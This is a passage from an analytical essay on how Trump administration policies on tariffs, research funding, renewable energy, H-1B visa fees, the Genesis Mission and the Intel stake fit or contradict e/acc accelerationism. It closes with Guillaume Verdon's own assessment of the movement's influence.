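The tariffs looked bad for AI at first. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most imports, including 32% on goods from Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. But he left out most chips, and nine days later he exempted servers, computers and smartphones too. His other tariffs also raised the price of steel and copper, which data centers need. The Star's *Big Tech gets what it wants* (2026) places the threats to break up Meta, the tariffs on Apple's suppliers and the limits on chip exports early in Trump's term. It reports that from the summer of 2025 the biggest technology companies got almost everything they wanted. Maiberg's argument about tariffs therefore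 holds best for the first half of 2025.

Krugman's argument is stronger on research. Six months into Trump's second term, he pointed out in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy* that the administration had slashed science funding and was denying visas to foreign scholars. He thought it ironic that technology leaders had helped make this possible. Trump also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept most of the agency's funding.

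Metcalf attributes the cuts in biomedical research to an unfounded belief that AI will soon replace most scientists, which would make the cuts accelerationist. A simpler explanation is that many Republicans distrusted universities and public health agencies. That distrust also explains why the National Science Foundation canceled grants on diversity and misinformation. A belief that AI will replace scientists would not readily explain the choice of those topics.

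The plainest contradiction was in energy policy. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum named two existential threats, an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI arms race, according to Climate Power's *Trump’s Plan to Sabotage America’s AI Race*. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had asked Republicans to keep the tax credits for renewable power. The budget law of July 2025 ended them for wind and solar projects that start late. Later that year, Trump cut more than $7 billion in grants for clean energy projects in sixteen states, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Attack on Renewable Energy Investments*.

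Climate Power's *MEMO* says that wind, solar and batteries made up 94% of new power capacity. The group campaigns for clean energy, and capacity figures overstate how much electricity wind and solar deliver because neither runs all day. Still, a government that wanted data centers as fast as possible would be unlikely to obstruct the sources that companies were building most. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, so the scale gives no reason to prefer gas to wind.

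The companies did not break with Trump over this. The New Republic's *Why Tech Companies Are Joining the GOP-Oil Alliance* attributes the industry's retreat from climate activism to its bet on AI. A company that can get power from a new gas plant may accept the loss of a tax credit, particularly if it also gets faster permits. So although the industry lost the argument about energy, it may not think it made a bad bargain.

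### Skilled immigration

Immigration is a clearer example of technologists' wishes conflicting with a central aim of Trump's voters. In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz asked for more skilled immigrants, and Trump seemed to agree. On the *All-In* podcast that June, he said that foreigners who graduate from American colleges should automatically get a green card, which gives permanent residence.

The row began on 22 December 2024, when Trump named Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI. Krishnan, who was born in India, had suggested a month earlier that Musk's team remove the country caps on green cards. By law, people from any one country can normally receive at most 7% of the roughly 140,000 green cards reserved for workers and their families each year, so Indian engineers can wait for decades. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, attacked the appointment as a betrayal of "America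 First". Sacks replied that Krishnan wanted to remove the limits for each country, not the overall limit.

The argument soon spread to the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Companies can get 85,000 new ones a year, but far more people apply. Musk, who once held an H-1B, threatened to "go to war" for the programme, while Bannon called it a scam. On 28 December Trump told the New York Post that he had always liked the visas. Krishnan kept his job, and the technologists appeared to have won the argument.

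Nine months later Trump took the opposite position, signing a proclamation on 19 September 2025 that required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. Fees had usually been a few thousand dollars. He said outsourcing companies were using the visa to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers. Lutnick told reporters that employers would pay every year, but the White House corrected him the next day, saying the fee was a single payment and didn't apply to existing visas.

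An H-1B worker can normally stay for six years, so the $100,000 fee comes to about $16,700 a year. A large AI company can afford that for a researcher it badly wants. A start-up hiring five engineers from abroad would owe $500,000 before any of them began work. Garry Tan of Y Combinator, one of the few prominent people to have used the e/acc label, objected that the fee would cripple start-ups and help technology centres overseas. Marketplace's *Why Big Tech leaders aligned themselves with White House politics this year* (2025) contrasts the fee with the administration's support for AI infrastructure.

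Officials later reduced the damage to AI companies. In October they said the fee didn't cover foreign students already in the country who switched to an H-1B, a common route for AI graduates. They also decided to weight the visa lottery towards better-paid workers, which should favour AI companies over outsourcing firms. The proclamation lets the homeland security secretary exempt a worker, a company or an entire industry. In December a federal judge upheld the fee against a challenge by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

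None of the published positions explains the whole episode. An administration committed to accelerationism would not have made foreign engineers so expensive to hire, and one committed to beating China would have had reason to recruit them, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021. Maiberg can count the fee as a setback for faster AI development, but the exemptions spared many of the people AI developers most wanted. Hausenloy's account of factions fits best, since populists got a visible restriction and the largest companies got ways around it, but it doesn't account for Trump's own changing views. In November 2025, when Fox News host Laura Ingraham told him America had plenty of talented workers, he answered that it lacked "certain talents".

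### The Genesis Mission and the Intel stake

Tariffs and visa fees could only slow AI development. In two other cases, the government tried to speed up technology, but it used methods that Verdon's philosophy gives reasons to distrust.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories so that researchers could train specialised AI models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the system working on one of them. Michael Kratsios leads the effort across agencies, and companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to take part.

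Accelerationists in the broad sense could easily support the mission, because it might speed up science and puts few restrictions on private developers. But officials choose the problems and own much of the equipment, whereas Verdon wants many independent groups exploring different ideas. The mission looks more like the "Manhattan Projects" that America First Policy Institute staff helped to draft in 2024, which suggests that it came from conservative plans for national strength.

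The Intel stake went further because it made the government a shareholder. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his ties to China. Two weeks later, with Tan still in the job, Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, just under 10% of the company, at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in total. The government paid with money that Intel was already due to receive, mostly grants under Biden's 2022 law to support American chipmaking.

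The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it didn't gain day-to-day control. It can buy more shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, called the stake a step towards socialism, while the socialist Senator Bernie Sanders supported it.

National primacy explains the deal well, since Intel is the only American company that makes advanced processors in the United States. The deal fits e/acc poorly because, in Verdon's account of markets, companies that fail to adapt should lose their place to better ones, and the stake helps a struggling incumbent survive. On the Data & Society panel, Alondra Nelson made a separate objection that Trump could negotiate a shareholding in private, while agencies usually have to publish a draft and take public comments before making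 a formal regulation.

### Verdon's own assessment

Verdon thinks the movement changed policy. "And we won, right? At least for now," he said of the fight against over-regulation, in a mid-2026 conversation in Berkeley with two documentary film-makers and Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*. He said he was aligned with the administration and called its AI policy good so far because it leaned towards "libertarian and deregulation".

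Guillaume Verdon argues that social media rewards strong agreement and strong disagreement, so opinion gathers at two extremes. He says only the "doomer" extreme existed when he arrived in the Bay Area, so he created the Beff Jezos character to build an opposing one. He believes policy follows wherever opinion gathers, which is why he called his posts part of a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds". He thinks the outcome would have been bad without that effort.

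Verdon's theory at least makes a claim about what would otherwise have happened, which most writers on e/acc avoid. It also explains how a few anonymous posters might matter without meeting any officials. But Verdon named no order or official that the movement had influenced, and he has an interest in its reputation because he runs a company that designs AI hardware. Public opinion moved against him, with large majorities of Republicans wanting AI safety rules, so his theory can be right only if what counts is the opinion of investors and founders. Andreessen and Tan did adopt the label, but they may have already held the beliefs.

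Verdon's views on government power are also hard to reconcile with some of what he welcomed. He told Hsu's colleagues that governments are "the last people I want in charge of AI". He argued that badly run companies go out of business, while bad governments usually survive. He wants AI companies and the state to remain separate, and he wants a constitutional right to own computing power. He had discussed a similar idea, a "Second Amendment for AI", in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

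Yet when he discussed Anthropic's clash with the administration over Mythos and Fable, he blamed the company, which he said had been too preoccupied with cyberattacks. He did not object to a commerce secretary using export law to force two American models off the market. He said he had once favoured pure decentralisation but now saw a need for some balance, though he still thought no regulation was best for now. While recounting how the movement began, he called the administration "more or less fair on AI" and conceded that the pendulum might be swinging back.
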